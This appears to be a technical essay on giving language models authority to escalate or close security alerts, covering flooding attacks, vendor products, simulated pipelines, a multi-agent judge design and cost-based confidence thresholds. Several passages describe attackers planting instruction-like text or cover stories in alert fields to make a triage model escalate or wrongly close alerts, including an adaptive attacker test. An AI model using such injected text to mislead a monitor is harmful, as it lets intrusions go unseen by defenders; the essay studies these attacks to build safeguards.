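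In Canale's simulation, one detection method found 62% of attacks within the analysts' budget of ten false positives a day. When he multiplied the number of people and the amount of traffic by ten but kept the same budget, that share fell to 32%, because each attack was competing with ten times as much harmless activity. No model was raising alerts in this test, but a model that escalates adds alerts to the same kind of queue, where they compete with other alerts for analysts' attention.

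### Deliberate flooding

An attacker who cannot silence the model may instead try to make it escalate too many alerts. This attack is older than language models. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) explains that the channel between a detection system and its operator has a fixed capacity, so an attacker can fill it. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes two tools from the early 2000s, Stick and Snot, that automated the attack. They read the published attack patterns of Snort, a free detection system, and sent traffic to match.

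A language model makes flooding easier in one respect, because the attacker no longer has to trigger a high-priority rule. They can trigger one that is easier to trigger, such as the rule for repeated web errors, and put alarming text in the user agent so that the model escalates the alert. A crude injection attempt may be enough, since Gemini 4 was more likely to call an attack malicious when it carried instruction-like text. A policy layer that escalates every alert the guardrail proxy refuses gives the attacker another way to cause escalations.

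If escalated alerts go first, an attacker who gets 200 alerts escalated pushes out everything the rules put in the first 200 places, including all 6 attack alerts. With 20 places reserved for escalated alerts, the same 200 alerts can take only those 20 places.

Flooding also wears down the people reading the queue. *RADAMS* (2021), a paper on protecting analysts' attention from fake attacks, models an operator who may abandon one alert when another arrives. An inspection can then end without a decision because the operator ran out of time or could not tell a feint from a real attack. A SOC could reduce these interruptions by releasing the AI model's escalations in hourly batches, but this would delay the genuine ones.

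Attackers can also target the model's capacity. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* states that the agent has no investigation queue and does not automatically analyse alerts beyond its limit. An attacker who uses up the limit with junk alerts can keep the agent from investigating later ones. Under the maximum rule, those later alerts keep the priority the rules gave them, so the SOC loses only the model's help.

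The usual defence against a flood of alerts is to group them. If 300 alerts share a rule and a sender, the queue can show them as one row with a count. Canale's results suggest that some grouping is necessary even without a flood. His recommended pipeline gathered all the alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours into a dossier, and it opened 4.3 dossiers for each detected attack. He warns that, at realistic attack rates, false dossiers would fill the analysts' day unless the SOC merged related alerts into incidents. He had not yet built that merging step.

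Like merging, grouping can hide an attack. An attacker might run a noisy scan from an address, wait until an analyst has dismissed the row, and then use the same address for a real break-in. To prevent this, the policy layer should group only alerts that the model raised and give each alert that the rules escalated its own row. It should build groups from data the attacker cannot write, and show a group as new whenever a different rule fires in it.

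Rate limits have a similar weakness. Canale's discount for rules that fire constantly gives a signal with score s, from a rule that fires f times a day, the weight

w = s / (1 + f/10)

The signal keeps half its original weight at 10 firings a day and a tenth at 90. This discount was the main reason his method produced so few false positives. But when the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the rule for programs never seen before lost nearly all its weight, and the method's recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. That noise came from ordinary software, but an attacker who can trigger a rule hundreds of times could exploit the same discount. The flood lowers R itself, so the maximum rule offers no protection.

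Capping the model's escalations is safer than lowering the priorities that the rules assign. Once the model reaches its daily limit, further alerts stay where the rules put them. The cap should apply per sender or per account as well as in total, so that one noisy source cannot use it all up. An attacker with many addresses can still exhaust the total, but the SOC then has the same queue it would have had without the model, except for the places it reserved for escalated alerts.

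### What products let the model close

Several vendors' products do more than escalate alerts. The vendors' documentation is more useful here than their advertising because it states which component changes an alert's status.

Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent resolves alerts it classifies as false positives. Incidents it classifies as real stay open for an analyst. The agent needs the "Alerts (manage)" permission for every kind of alert it handles. Microsoft recommends giving it only the permissions its tasks require, which follows least privilege for access, but those tasks include closing alerts. Microsoft also tells customers to disable tuning rules that resolve alerts the agent should triage, so the agent makes decisions that fixed rules used to make.

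AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers an incident response service that archives findings from GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detector, when it determines they are benign. Customers can still view these findings under "Archived". The service triages using context such as known network addresses and expected accounts, so these closures need not involve a language model.

Google lets customers decide in their playbooks whether the agent's verdict can close an alert. The agent returns a verdict and a confidence level, and the example in the documentation sends high-confidence false positives to a "Close Alert" step and less certain ones to an analyst. TechInformed also reported in June 2026 that the agent supports closing alerts.

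| Product | What closes an alert judged harmless | What the customer can set |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | The agent | Which kinds of alert it handles |
| AWS Security Incident Response | The service, by archiving | Context such as known addresses |
| Google Triage and Investigation Agent | The customer's playbook | Whether a verdict leads to closing, and at what confidence |
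| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Any automation the customer builds | When and how automated actions occur |
| Datadog Bits Security Analyst | A user, from the investigation panel | Which rules and severities it investigates |

Escalate-only authority is easiest to set up with the Google, CrowdStrike and Datadog products. With Google's agent, for instance, a team can leave out the branch that closes alerts and connect a true-positive verdict to a step that raises the priority. With Microsoft's agent, a team can prevent automatic closing for a type of alert by switching the agent off for that type, but then it also loses the agent's help with escalation.

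The CrowdStrike row comes from a product announcement and is less precise than the other rows. CrowdStrike also reports that its system agrees with the company's experts on more than 98% of triage decisions. This figure has the same weakness as Stellar Cyber's agreement rate.

### When automatic closing misses fewer attacks

Automated triage saves time mainly by closing alerts. AWS says its service filters out more than 99% of the findings it processes. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails users report as suspicious are harmless, and that its agent resolves these automatically. A model that could only escalate alerts would leave all of these open.

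The stronger objection is that a fallible model that looks at every alert may miss fewer attacks than careful analysts who never reach most of the queue. Refusing to let a model close alerts protects those that analysts would have read, and many teams read only a fraction. VentureBeat reports that even fully staffed teams can handle only 22% of their alerts, and that over 60% of teams have admitted to ignoring alerts that later proved critical. In a Dropzone survey described by IT Pro, only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. SentinelOne told Help Net Security that its system investigates nearly three times as many alerts as its customers' analysts reach by hand. Two of these sources sell automation, but few practitioners would dispute that SOCs leave many alerts unread.

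A simple comparison shows when this is true. Let c be the share of attack alerts that analysts read today, and m the share that the model would close. If analysts can read everything the model leaves open, they will read a share of 1 − m. Automatic closing therefore finds more attack alerts when

m < 1 − c

In the example SOC, c is 60%, which gives the earlier break-even rate of 40%. Gemini 4's rate in Canale's experiment was just below that, at 36%, while the best simple approach that Tsegai and colleagues tested was just above it, at 40.4%. A team that reads 22% of its alerts in no useful order could accept any rate below 78%, so every model and approach in those two experiments would pass. For a team that already reads every alert, any wrong closure makes things worse.

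If analysts misjudge the same share of attack alerts whether or not the model can close alerts, their mistakes do not change the comparison. But they may well make fewer mistakes when the queue is shorter, which would favour letting the model close alerts.

Suppose the model from the displacement example triaged all 1,000 alerts and closed those it did not flag. Analysts would then read 106 alerts a day, including 7 from attacks. If the model could only escalate and the SOC added no staff, they would read 200, including between 6.1 and 6.3 from attacks. They would have to read all 283 to reach 8.8 from attacks. For a SOC that cannot add capacity, this comparison favors letting the model close alerts.

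Nearly all of the disagreement concerns the first 200 alerts. Among the other 800, analysts read the same 83 whether the policy layer closes the remaining 717 or leaves them at the bottom of the queue. Closing those 717 therefore saves no time, and it marks any attacks among them as resolved. Among the first 200, closing removes about 176 alerts, including 1.8 attack alerts on average, which frees enough time for the team to read the 83 raised alerts and find 2.8 other attack alerts. The team finds more attacks on average this way, but it misses some that the rules had already ranked as suspicious, while the ones it gains are attacks the rules had ranked low.

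It also depends on m staying at the value the team measured. The maximum rule holds whatever the attacker writes, but the attacker's text can change m and therefore the result of the comparison with c. In Canale's adaptive test, Flash-lite's rate was 74%, far above the 40% that the example SOC could tolerate, while Gemini 4's rate of 29% would still have been within that limit.

Escalate-only authority is therefore the better choice for alerts that the team already reads reliably, especially where one missed attack would do great harm or where attackers write much of the evidence. It also suits a team that has time for the additional reading. Automatic closing has the better case where there are far more alerts than the team can read, the existing ranking is poor, and the team has measured m on its own kinds of attack, including attacks that include text written to mislead the model. A SOC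 can use both designs by setting a fixed policy that permits automatic closing for only some alerts.

User-reported emails are a hard case. If more than 90% are harmless and they arrive in no useful order, letting the model close them saves a great deal of work, while the maximum rule saves none as long as analysts must read every report. But the sender of a phishing email writes almost everything the model reads, so the most important evidence is what the sender cannot write, such as the mail system's authentication results and the record of who clicked the link.

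## Letting the model close some alerts under a fixed policy

A SOC that cannot review every alert may accept that automatic closing will miss some attacks. It can still decide which alerts a model may close and under what conditions a verdict takes effect. The designs below range from giving the model no authority to close alerts to letting it close any alert after other models have challenged the proposed verdict.

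### Closing by fixed query

The first step in Elastic's internal pipeline closes alerts without a model. The company's principle is that "any check that can be resolved by a query should be a query". A query gives the same answer every time and uses no tokens, while Elastic's triage model uses about 50,000 tokens to close an alert.

Engineers decide in advance which checks apply to an alert. When they write a detection rule, they tag it with a category such as "Triage: Workstation" or "Triage: Asset". Every alert from the rule carries the tag, and the workflow runs only the checks for that category. The tag describes what a false positive looks like for that rule, so a colleague can review it along with the rule. The workflow also tags each closed alert with the check that matched, for example "Closed: Okta PMFA IP". If engineers later find a fault in that check, they can search for its tag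 and reopen all of those alerts.

The weak point is that, for alerts from cloud and sign-in services, a single match among up to 16 queries closes the alert, so each new query adds another way to close an alert about a real attack. These queries check whether the network address belongs to known company infrastructure, and an intruder who controls an employee's laptop in the office could pass that test. A stricter workflow would also check for evidence against the harmless explanation, such as a new mail-forwarding rule, and keep the alert open if it found any.

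Engineers can test a query by running it over alerts from past confirmed attacks. This test is more dependable than a similar test of a model, because the query will treat an identical record the same way in production. But fixed queries can close only the kinds of false positive that someone already understands.

### One alert in Canale's pipeline

Canale's complete pipeline lets a model close alerts, but ordinary code first excludes the most serious ones. In the payroll server example, a web engineer's account attaches a debugger to the payroll program, and the command line includes a claim that this is approved maintenance. The scores below are invented, but the formulas and limits are Canale's.

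The account first opens a session on the payroll server, which it has never used before. A detector gives this signal a score of 0.8, and its rule fires twice a day. A signal that scored at least 0.9, from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, would go straight to analysts. This signal scores too low for that direct path, so the pipeline applies its discount for rules that fire often, which gives a weight w of 0.8 / (1 + 2/10), or 0.67. It then updates the account's risk score r:

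new r = 1 − (1 − old r) × (1 − w)

The account's risk has risen from 0 to 0.67, just below the 0.7 needed for an alert. A few minutes later the debugger sets off another rule, which has a score of 0.6 and fires five times a day, giving it a weight of 0.4. The risk rises to 1 − (1 − 0.67) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.80, and the pipeline raises an alert.

The policy layer now checks the risk score. It sends any alert scoring 0.9 or more straight to an analyst, without a model reading it. This alert would have scored 0.92 if the debugger signal had scored 0.75 and come from a rule that almost never fires. Its actual score is 0.80, so it goes to Gemini 4 with the maintenance story in it. The policy layer closes the alert only if the model returns "benign" with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. The alert stays in the queue if the model returns "malicious", "needs review", or "benign" with a lower confidence,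 such as 0.85.

The detection stage links people, devices, programs and other items that appear in the same events, and passes 40% of a signal's weight to each linked item. The two signals on the account therefore also add risk to the payroll server and the engineer's laptop, which may trigger alerts of their own.

The risk from each signal halves every six hours. If the intruder had waited six hours before starting the debugger, the first signal would have counted for only 0.33 and the total would have reached 0.60, too low to trigger an alert. A longer half-life would keep more of the first signal but produce more false positives. In a simpler version of the detector, lengthening it from one hour to 24 raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day. Canale suggests a separate detector for slow attacks.

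### What remained for the model to decide

Canale ran the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods containing 209 attacks. The detection stage found 127 of them. Of these, 102 (80%) reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, either by the direct path or because an alert had a risk of 0.9 or more. The other 25 depended on the model's verdicts. With Gemini 4, all 25 also reached analysts, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

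The 102 attacks matter more to a security reviewer than the 25, because keeping them does not depend on the model's quality. If an attacker made the model answer "benign" with full confidence every time, this pipeline would lose 25 of the 127 detected attacks. A pipeline that let the model close any alert could lose all of them, and one that let it only escalate alerts would lose none. The 80% figure comes from one simulation, so another SOC would have to measure its own by replaying alerts from known attacks.

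Canale also tried other models in the same position, and their results show how much the remaining 25 cases depended on which model he used. The local model has 4 billion parameters. He trained it on simulated alerts and could run it on his own hardware.

| Model at the end of the pipeline | Cases lost, of the 25 it decided | False positives left per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
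| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Local model, one pass over the training examples | 15 | 2.2 |
| Local model, one pass plus reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Local model, two passes | 0 | 10.2 |

The local model that left the fewest false positives lost 15 cases. A team comparing models only by how short they made the queue would have picked it.

After finalizing the pipeline's settings, Canale generated three more periods. On these, Gemini 4 again left 5.8 false positives a day, down from 20.0, but it lost four of the 128 attacks that the detection stage had found. He concludes that the pipeline's perfect result was specific to the first three periods.

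### Why so few attacks disappeared

Gemini 4 still made many mistakes. Over the first three periods, it read 395 alerts with evidence of an attack and closed 109 of them, or 28%, not far below the 36% in Canale's earlier experiment. Those 109 were nearly two-thirds of all the alerts it closed. No case disappeared, because each attack still had at least one alert left.

If a model closes 28% of attack alerts and its errors are independent, it will close every alert from an attack that raises three about 2% of the time. Real errors are less independent, since alerts about one intruder may contain the same misleading details, but an attack that raises several alerts is still much less likely to be missed than one that raises a single alert.

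Canale also removed the pipeline's features and added them back one at a time, using recorded model answers. Each row of the table adds one feature to the row above. The local model is the one trained for a single pass.

| Arrangement | Attacks left in the queue: Gemini 4 | False positives per day: Gemini 4 | Attacks left in the queue: local model | False positives per day: local model | Model calls |
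|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection stage, no model | 60.7% | 17.8 | 60.7% | 17.8 | 0 |
| Model reads every alert, without the stricter limits | 58.7% | 3.3 | 50.1% | 0.9 | 596 |
| Closes only at confidence of 0.9 or more and risk below 0.9 | 60.7% | 5.8 | 51.6% | 2.0 | 596 |
| Direct path for severe signals | 60.7% | 6.0 | 53.5% | 2.2 | 596 |
| Risk checked before the model call | 60.7% | 6.0 | 53.5% | 2.2 | 482 |

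The last two rows show 6.0 false positives instead of 5.8 because the recorded answers differed from the original run on one harmless alert.

Better input made the largest difference. In the earlier experiment, Gemini 4 worked from the output of a simpler detection stage and lost 12 of 39 detected cases. In this one, the detection rules had exceptions for routine activity, and the links between people and machines gave the model more of the evidence from each attack. Gemini 4 lost only four cases, even without the stricter limits. Because the experiments differ in several ways, it is unclear how much of the gain came from cleaner evidence and how much from having more alerts per attack.

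The limits on risk and confidence saved those four cases but added 2.5 false positives a day. They cannot make up for poor input. When Canale added the same limits to flash-lite behind the simpler detection stage, it closed 17 attack alerts, down from 31, but still lost 11 cases, down from 17. False positives rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

Checking the risk before calling the model changed no outcome, because the limits would have kept the high-risk alerts open anyway. It avoided 19% of the model calls, and analysts received the most serious alerts without waiting for the model's answer.

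If a SOC merged related alerts into incidents and let the model's verdict close a whole incident, one mistake would close every alert in it, and having multiple alerts would no longer protect against a wrong verdict. The policy layer should therefore evaluate each alert separately and keep the incident open until all its alerts are closed.

### The adaptive attacker against the whole pipeline

Canale repeated his test with an attacker that rewrites its cover stories after seeing the model's verdicts. Of the 25 attacks that depended on the model, only eight had an alert containing text the attacker could write. The attacker wrote one story per attack and put it in every field it controlled. It saw the verdict on one alert and had four attempts. To succeed, it had to get every alert from the attack closed.

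It targeted seven of the eight attacks and erased none. Twice it got Gemini 4 to close the alert it was watching, but each of those attacks had another alert that it could not reach. The eighth attack had only one alert, which Gemini 4 kept open in the original run but closed when Canale scored it again with no added text.

Seven attacks are too few to estimate a success rate. The attacker was a small model with a spending limit, and it changed only the text. Once a risk score decides which alerts a model may close, attackers have a reason to lower the score. They could wait several hours between steps, as in the payroll example, or trigger a rule so often that the pipeline discounts it. A team should test these tactics as well as cover stories.

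### Limits based on the model's own answer

Some products rely mainly on the model's stated confidence. In the alert analysis workflow of Elastic Security 9.5, an engineer or SOC manager chooses the model, the detection rules that take part and the confidence required, including a threshold for closing alerts automatically. According to a post by Maggie Musquez, a security automation engineer at Elastic, the company's own SOC has decided to let AI close 12% of its cases autonomously. The post also reports the accuracy of the AI's verdicts at every confidence level, which a team needs to know before it chooses a threshold.

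A confidence threshold can reduce errors. In one of Canale's simulated periods, requiring a confidence of at least 0.9 kept open 16 alerts that Gemini 4 would have closed and 26 that flash-lite would have closed. But the model generates the confidence value itself, so an attacker who can change the verdict may be able to change the confidence too. The threshold can also fail without an attacker. Canale's local models gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because their training examples always had, so the threshold never stopped them from closing an alert.

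In a setup like Elastic's, the list of participating rules limits the model's privilege. If the model starts labeling every alert harmless with high confidence, it can close all alerts from those rules but none from the others. A reviewer can gauge the worst possible outcome by counting the past attacks that raised alerts only from participating rules.

### Closing after an independent challenge

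AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), designed by Tsegai and colleagues, gives models authority over every alert and tries to make their decisions more reliable. Its four agents, each a language model with its own role, share an append-only record of the investigation:

1. The Strategist decides what evidence it needs and requests searches. The Executor runs them and writes the results into the record.
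2. When the Strategist has enough evidence or has used up its searches for the round, it must commit to a proposed verdict, citing the entries that support it.
3. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for missing information that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs the proposal against the challenge. It either makes the final decision or orders another round and names the evidence to collect.

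Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while dismissing one requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

Suppose the alert is for one failed page request. The Strategist searches for sign-ins from the sender's address, finds none and proposes dismissal. The simpler approaches in ALERT-BENCH often stopped here and closed the alert. In AIDA, the Adversary can object that nobody has searched for other failed requests from the same address, and the Judge can order that search. If the search finds 300 failed requests in two minutes, the Strategist can change its proposal. The earlier proposal stays in the record, so a reviewer can see what changed the verdict.

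The researchers tested AIDA and the five simpler approaches on the same 1,247 alerts, using the same underlying model. AIDA closed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five, and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. That works out to escalating 218 of the 225 attack alerts and about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so even a perfect system would have escalated almost as many alerts.

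The separate Judge seems to account for part of the improvement. It corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones, whereas self-review in the simpler approaches did more harm than good. Removing the Judge lowered AIDA's F1 score from 0.952 to 0.895. F1 combines the share of attack alerts caught with the share of escalations that were real attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.5 9B, also reached 0.952 with the full design, so the structure can help even without a large model.

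If both error rates held in the example SOC, analysts would receive about 21 alerts a day, nearly 10 of them from attacks. The rates may well not hold, because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts, nearly all the attack alerts came from two web-server rules, and the recorded attackers had written nothing to mislead a model. Testing AIDA on a different campaign would be much more informative than running it again on this one.

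### Whether a model judge limits privilege

The Judge does not limit the privileges of the system as a whole. If a cover story misled all four agents, AIDA could close any alert it received, and no ordinary code would stop it.

One can argue the other side from another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, which favours requiring two parties to agree before an action is allowed. In AIDA, the Strategist cannot close an alert without the Judge's agreement, so its authority is limited. But this protects against deception only if the same trick cannot fool both. The Strategist and the Judge both read evidence that includes the attacker's text, and if they run on the same model, that text may well mislead both. The Adversary might object, but only if it detects the problem.

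It makes more sense to treat the Judge as a way to reduce errors. It can lower the share of attack alerts that a model closes, and so make automatic closing worthwhile for more teams. A designer should still assume that the Judge can be wrong about any alert it is allowed to decide.

Code can take over part of the Judge's work. Before accepting a dismissal, the policy layer could check that a fixed set of searches had run without errors. It could also require at least one record that supports the harmless explanation and comes from a source the attacker cannot write to, such as the change system. If the agents ran out of rounds without meeting these conditions, the alert would stay open. A model would still judge what the records mean, but it could no longer close an alert after three searches that found nothing.

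AIDA could also replace Gemini 4 in a pipeline like Canale's, behind the direct path and the risk limit, though Canale did not test that combination. The risk limit would cap the damage from a deceived Judge, and the challenge might save more of the cases left to the model.

### Waiting before closing, and reopening

Evidence that an alert was wrongly judged harmless often arrives after the verdict. In the payroll example, the alert comes at 02:10, but the intruder might not copy any data until 03:40. A model that reads the alert at 02:11 can't take the copying into account.

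Delaying closure allows later evidence to be considered. When the model returns a verdict that meets the policy's conditions, the policy layer marks the alert "pending" and waits, say, 24 hours. If no new signal appears for the same account or machine, it closes the alert. If one does, it cancels the closure and sends the alert and the new signal to an analyst. The delay also lets the SOC connect signals that are further apart in time than it could with a risk score that halves every six hours.

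Material that the model reads, such as Elastic's context note, must not list a pending alert as a false positive until the waiting period ends, because the verdict is untested before then.

Delaying closure does not help against an attack that produces no further signals or an intruder who finishes within an hour. To set the length of the delay, a team can measure how long after the first alert the next one arrived in the company's past incidents, then choose a period that would have covered most of those gaps.

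Automatic reopening does the same job for alerts that are already closed. Useful triggers include:

- a high-risk alert about the same account or machine
- a network address that appears on a list of known bad addresses after the closure
- a change ticket that turns out to be forged or that someone withdraws
- a fault in the query, prompt or model version that closed the alert

The last trigger works only if each closure records which version made it, as Elastic's tags do for queries. The SOC also has to keep the underlying logs for as long as it might reopen an alert, or the analyst will have little to review.

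Elastic already does something similar for open cases. When a new alert joins a case, the workflow reruns its triage agents and replaces the old summary only if the verdict changes or important new evidence appears. It stops doing so once an analyst takes over the case. A SOC could apply the same trigger to closed cases, but a reopened alert should go to a person, because the model that accepted the original explanation could close the alert again.

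Reopening can also fill the queue. An intruder who sets off one serious alert on a busy server might cause hundreds of old ones to reopen. The policy layer can group these under the new alert, so the analyst sees the history without working through each item separately.

### Alerts that no verdict may close

Some alerts are poor candidates for automatic closing even when the model's confidence is high. A team can list systems where a missed attack would be especially damaging, such as the identity system, the backups and the payroll server, and have the policy layer block the model from closing alerts about them.

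The name of the asset must come from a trustworthy record, not from text in the alert. If the policy layer cannot identify the machine, it should treat the machine as protected. A ban on closing alerts about protected assets still has a gap. An intruder may take over an ordinary laptop and then use it to reach the payroll server, but the alert about the laptop names no protected asset. The policy layer can narrow the gap by extending the ban to accounts and machines that have recently connected to a protected system, though for a server that everyone uses, this would cover most of the company.

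The policy needs a separate list of alert types that the model may not close, and Canale's results suggest that emergency access should be on it. In separate tests on types of attack left out of training, his small models wrongly closed between 10 and 55 of 56 alerts about emergency access without a matching incident, depending on how he had trained them. The person requesting access writes the reason for it, so an intruder can supply the explanation that the model is most likely to check for.

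Losses from a trial can show what else to add to the policy. Of the 15 cases that the least cautious local model lost in the complete pipeline, eight involved either unusually large reads of stored data or a service making a kind of call it had never made before. Banning the model from closing alerts for those two types of activity would have kept all eight cases in the queue, but it would also have left more harmless alerts to read. Choosing the types after seeing the losses makes the ban look better than it would on new attacks, so the team should test it on attacks that it did not use to choose them.

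In line with fail-safe defaults, the policy layer should list the alert types the model may close, rather than those it may not, so that alerts from a new detection rule stay open until someone decides otherwise. For models trained on a company's own history, Canale proposes a related rule that would block automatic closure when an alert contains signals absent from the training data. He did not test it, but the policy layer could apply it without any input from the model.

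## Sending uncertain outputs to human analysts

A fixed policy still leaves some alerts to the model's verdict. For some of these, the model will return a low-confidence verdict or none at all, and those alerts should go to an analyst. How many go to analysts depends on the confidence required for the model to close an alert. Canale set that limit at 90%, but a team can derive its own from how much harm errors would cause.

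### A limit derived from costs

Under Chow's reject rule, a classifier that may decline to answer should do so when the penalty for declining is smaller than the penalty for the errors it would otherwise make. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the rule to Chow's 1970 work, which set an explicit penalty for declining.

In triage, declining means sending the alert to an analyst. Let r be the cost of a review, M the cost of a missed attack and p the probability that the alert comes from an attack. Let h be the chance that an analyst who reads an attack alert still misses the attack. Closing the alert then costs p × M on average, while sending it to an analyst costs r + p × h × M. Closing is cheaper when

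p < r / (M × (1 − h))

Suppose a review costs 20 dollars, a missed attack costs 20,000 dollars, and analysts never miss an attack. A review is then worth its cost if the chance of an attack is above 0.1% (20 divided by 20,000), so the policy layer should close an alert only if it is at least 99.9% likely to be harmless. Even if the confidence figures were perfectly accurate, a 90% threshold would let the policy layer close alerts with up to a 10% chance of being attacks. That threshold would make sense only if a missed attack cost 200 dollars, ten times as much as a review.

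Analysts' mistakes raise the limit, because a review that misses the attack is wasted. If analysts miss one attack in five, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, also count the cost of reviewers mistaking harmless cases for serious ones. If analysts misjudged 2% of harmless alerts this way and each mistake wasted 500 dollars, the average review would cost about 10 dollars more, which alone would raise the limit from 0.1% to 0.15%.

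A model can exceed this limit even when almost all of its closures are correct. In the example SOC, the model that closes 90% of the harmless alerts and 30% of the attack alerts makes 894 closures a day, 3 of them attack alerts. The average closed alert therefore has a 0.34% chance of being from an attack, more than three times the limit. On average, each closure saves a 20-dollar review but costs 67 dollars in missed attacks.

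To stay below 0.1% on average, a model that closes 90% of harmless alerts could close at most about 9% of attack alerts. Neither Gemini 4 in Canale's first triage experiment nor any of the simple approaches in ALERT-BENCH came close to that limit. AIDA would meet it if its rate held elsewhere.

M should be estimated carefully, because wrongly closing one alert doesn't always mean missing the attack. If only one wrongly closed alert in four leads to a lost case, the average cost of a wrong closure falls to 5,000 dollars and the limit rises to 0.4%. In the first three periods of Canale's complete pipeline, Gemini 4 wrongly closed many alerts without losing a case. A limit based on the full cost of an attack for every wrong closure can therefore be much too strict, provided the attack's other alerts reach someone.

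A review also costs more when every analyst is busy, because reading one more alert means leaving another unread. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) handles this by fixing the number of reviews and looking for the thresholds that make the best use of them. If the least suspicious alert that analysts now read has a 1% chance of being from an attack, replacing it gives up 200 dollars of expected protection, so the practical limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. Alerts below that limit can stay open at the bottom of the queue.

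Muric and Minton's framework uses two thresholds. The software rejects cases with probabilities below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest to people. Having people review the cases nearest 50% gets the most cases right, but triage should not follow that rule, because an alert with a 5% chance of being from an attack still deserves attention. A triage system needs no upper threshold if analysts read every alert that the model does not close. Muric and Minton found in simulations that the number of genuine cases found depended mainly on the lower threshold, but they assumed accurate probabilities and reviewers who make no mistakes, neither of which a SOC has.

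### Checking a model's confidence

The cost formula requires a probability, and a model's stated confidence may not be one. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. A team can check calibration using alerts whose true origin it knows and that nobody used to train the model or write its prompt. The team groups these alerts by stated confidence and counts the errors in each group.

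The invented results below cover 1,500 alerts that a model labelled benign.

| Stated confidence | Alerts | From attacks | Share from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |

This model is right more often than its confidence suggests, but even its most confident answers have an error rate above the 0.1% limit. If the policy layer closed every alert with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would be wrong in 1.2% of closures. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would increase that to 1.5%, fifteen times the limit, because the model's confidence ranks the alerts in the wrong order.

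Doku proves that raising a confidence threshold never makes the accepted answers less accurate if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than everything above it. He calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone and recommends checking held-out data for such zones before deployment. Cover stories could plausibly create an inversion zone in triage, because a good explanation can make a model confident in a wrong answer.

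The middle row contains only one attack, so the difference could be due to chance. Measuring a very low error rate directly takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of closures are wrong, a team would have to examine about 3,000 closed alerts and find no attacks. At five minutes per alert, that is 250 hours of work, and a five-minute check would miss some attacks.

Testing the model on known attacks is easier. In the example SOC, the cost limit allowed the model to close at most 9% of attack alerts. If the model closes none of 32 alerts, each from a different attack, the team can rule out a rate above 9% with 95% confidence. This method relies on an estimate of how common attacks are in the queue and on test attacks that resemble future ones.

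The Brier score, a common single-number measure of the quality of stated probabilities, is the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Canale reports scores of 0.25 and 0.18 for the stated confidence of the two Gemini models, so one of them did no better than always answering 50%, but Canale does not specify which.

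The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart, so a poor score doesn't show which of the two is weak. A useless forecaster can also get a good score when attacks are rare. In the example SOC, a program that gave every alert a 1% chance of being an attack would score about 0.01. The table of errors by confidence is more useful for setting a threshold.

The detection system's risk score needs the same check. Canale measured a Brier score of 0.24 for his simpler method of combining signals and 0.10 for the method in the complete pipeline. He treats the risk scores from both methods as ways to rank alerts, not as probabilities, so a risk of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of an attack.

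A constant confidence value, like the 0.9 that disabled the gate for Canale's fine-tuned models, is easier to catch because a team can see it by plotting the confidence values from one day's alerts, without any labels. Canale recommends leaving confidence out of the training examples and having code compute it from something other than the model's written answer, but he did not test this.

### Other ways to measure uncertainty

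One measure of uncertainty is the probability the model assigns to its verdict. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and some services let software read these probabilities. Code can compare the probabilities of "benign" and "malicious" at the point where the verdict begins, then calibrate the result on labelled alerts. This works less well if the model writes out its reasoning first, because that text may push the probability of one answer close to 100%, even if the reasoning is poor.

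Another approach is to run the model several times and send the alert to an analyst when the answers differ. Agreement between runs of the same model is weak evidence that the answer is right. The majority vote in ALERT-BENCH still closed over half of the attack alerts, and a repeat run in Canale's first triage experiment reproduced every wrong closure.

Agreement between different methods is more informative. The five simple approaches in ALERT-BENCH unanimously dismissed 879 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, but only 26 of the 225 attack alerts. In a queue where 1% of alerts come from attacks, about 0.14% of the unanimously dismissed alerts would come from attacks, close to the 0.1% limit. This method requires investigating each alert five times.

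Conformal prediction takes a different route and gives each alert a set of labels that remain plausible. Singh and colleagues favour a class-conditional version, which calibrates each label separately. For the label "attack", it works as follows:

1. Collect n alerts from known attacks that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the model's probability of an attack, so a high score means that the model thought an attack unlikely.
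3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new alert, keep "attack" in the set if the alert's score is no higher than q.

Repeating the same steps with harmless alerts determines whether "harmless" belongs in the set. The policy layer closes the alert only if "harmless" is the only label in the set. If the set contains both labels or neither, the alert goes to an analyst.

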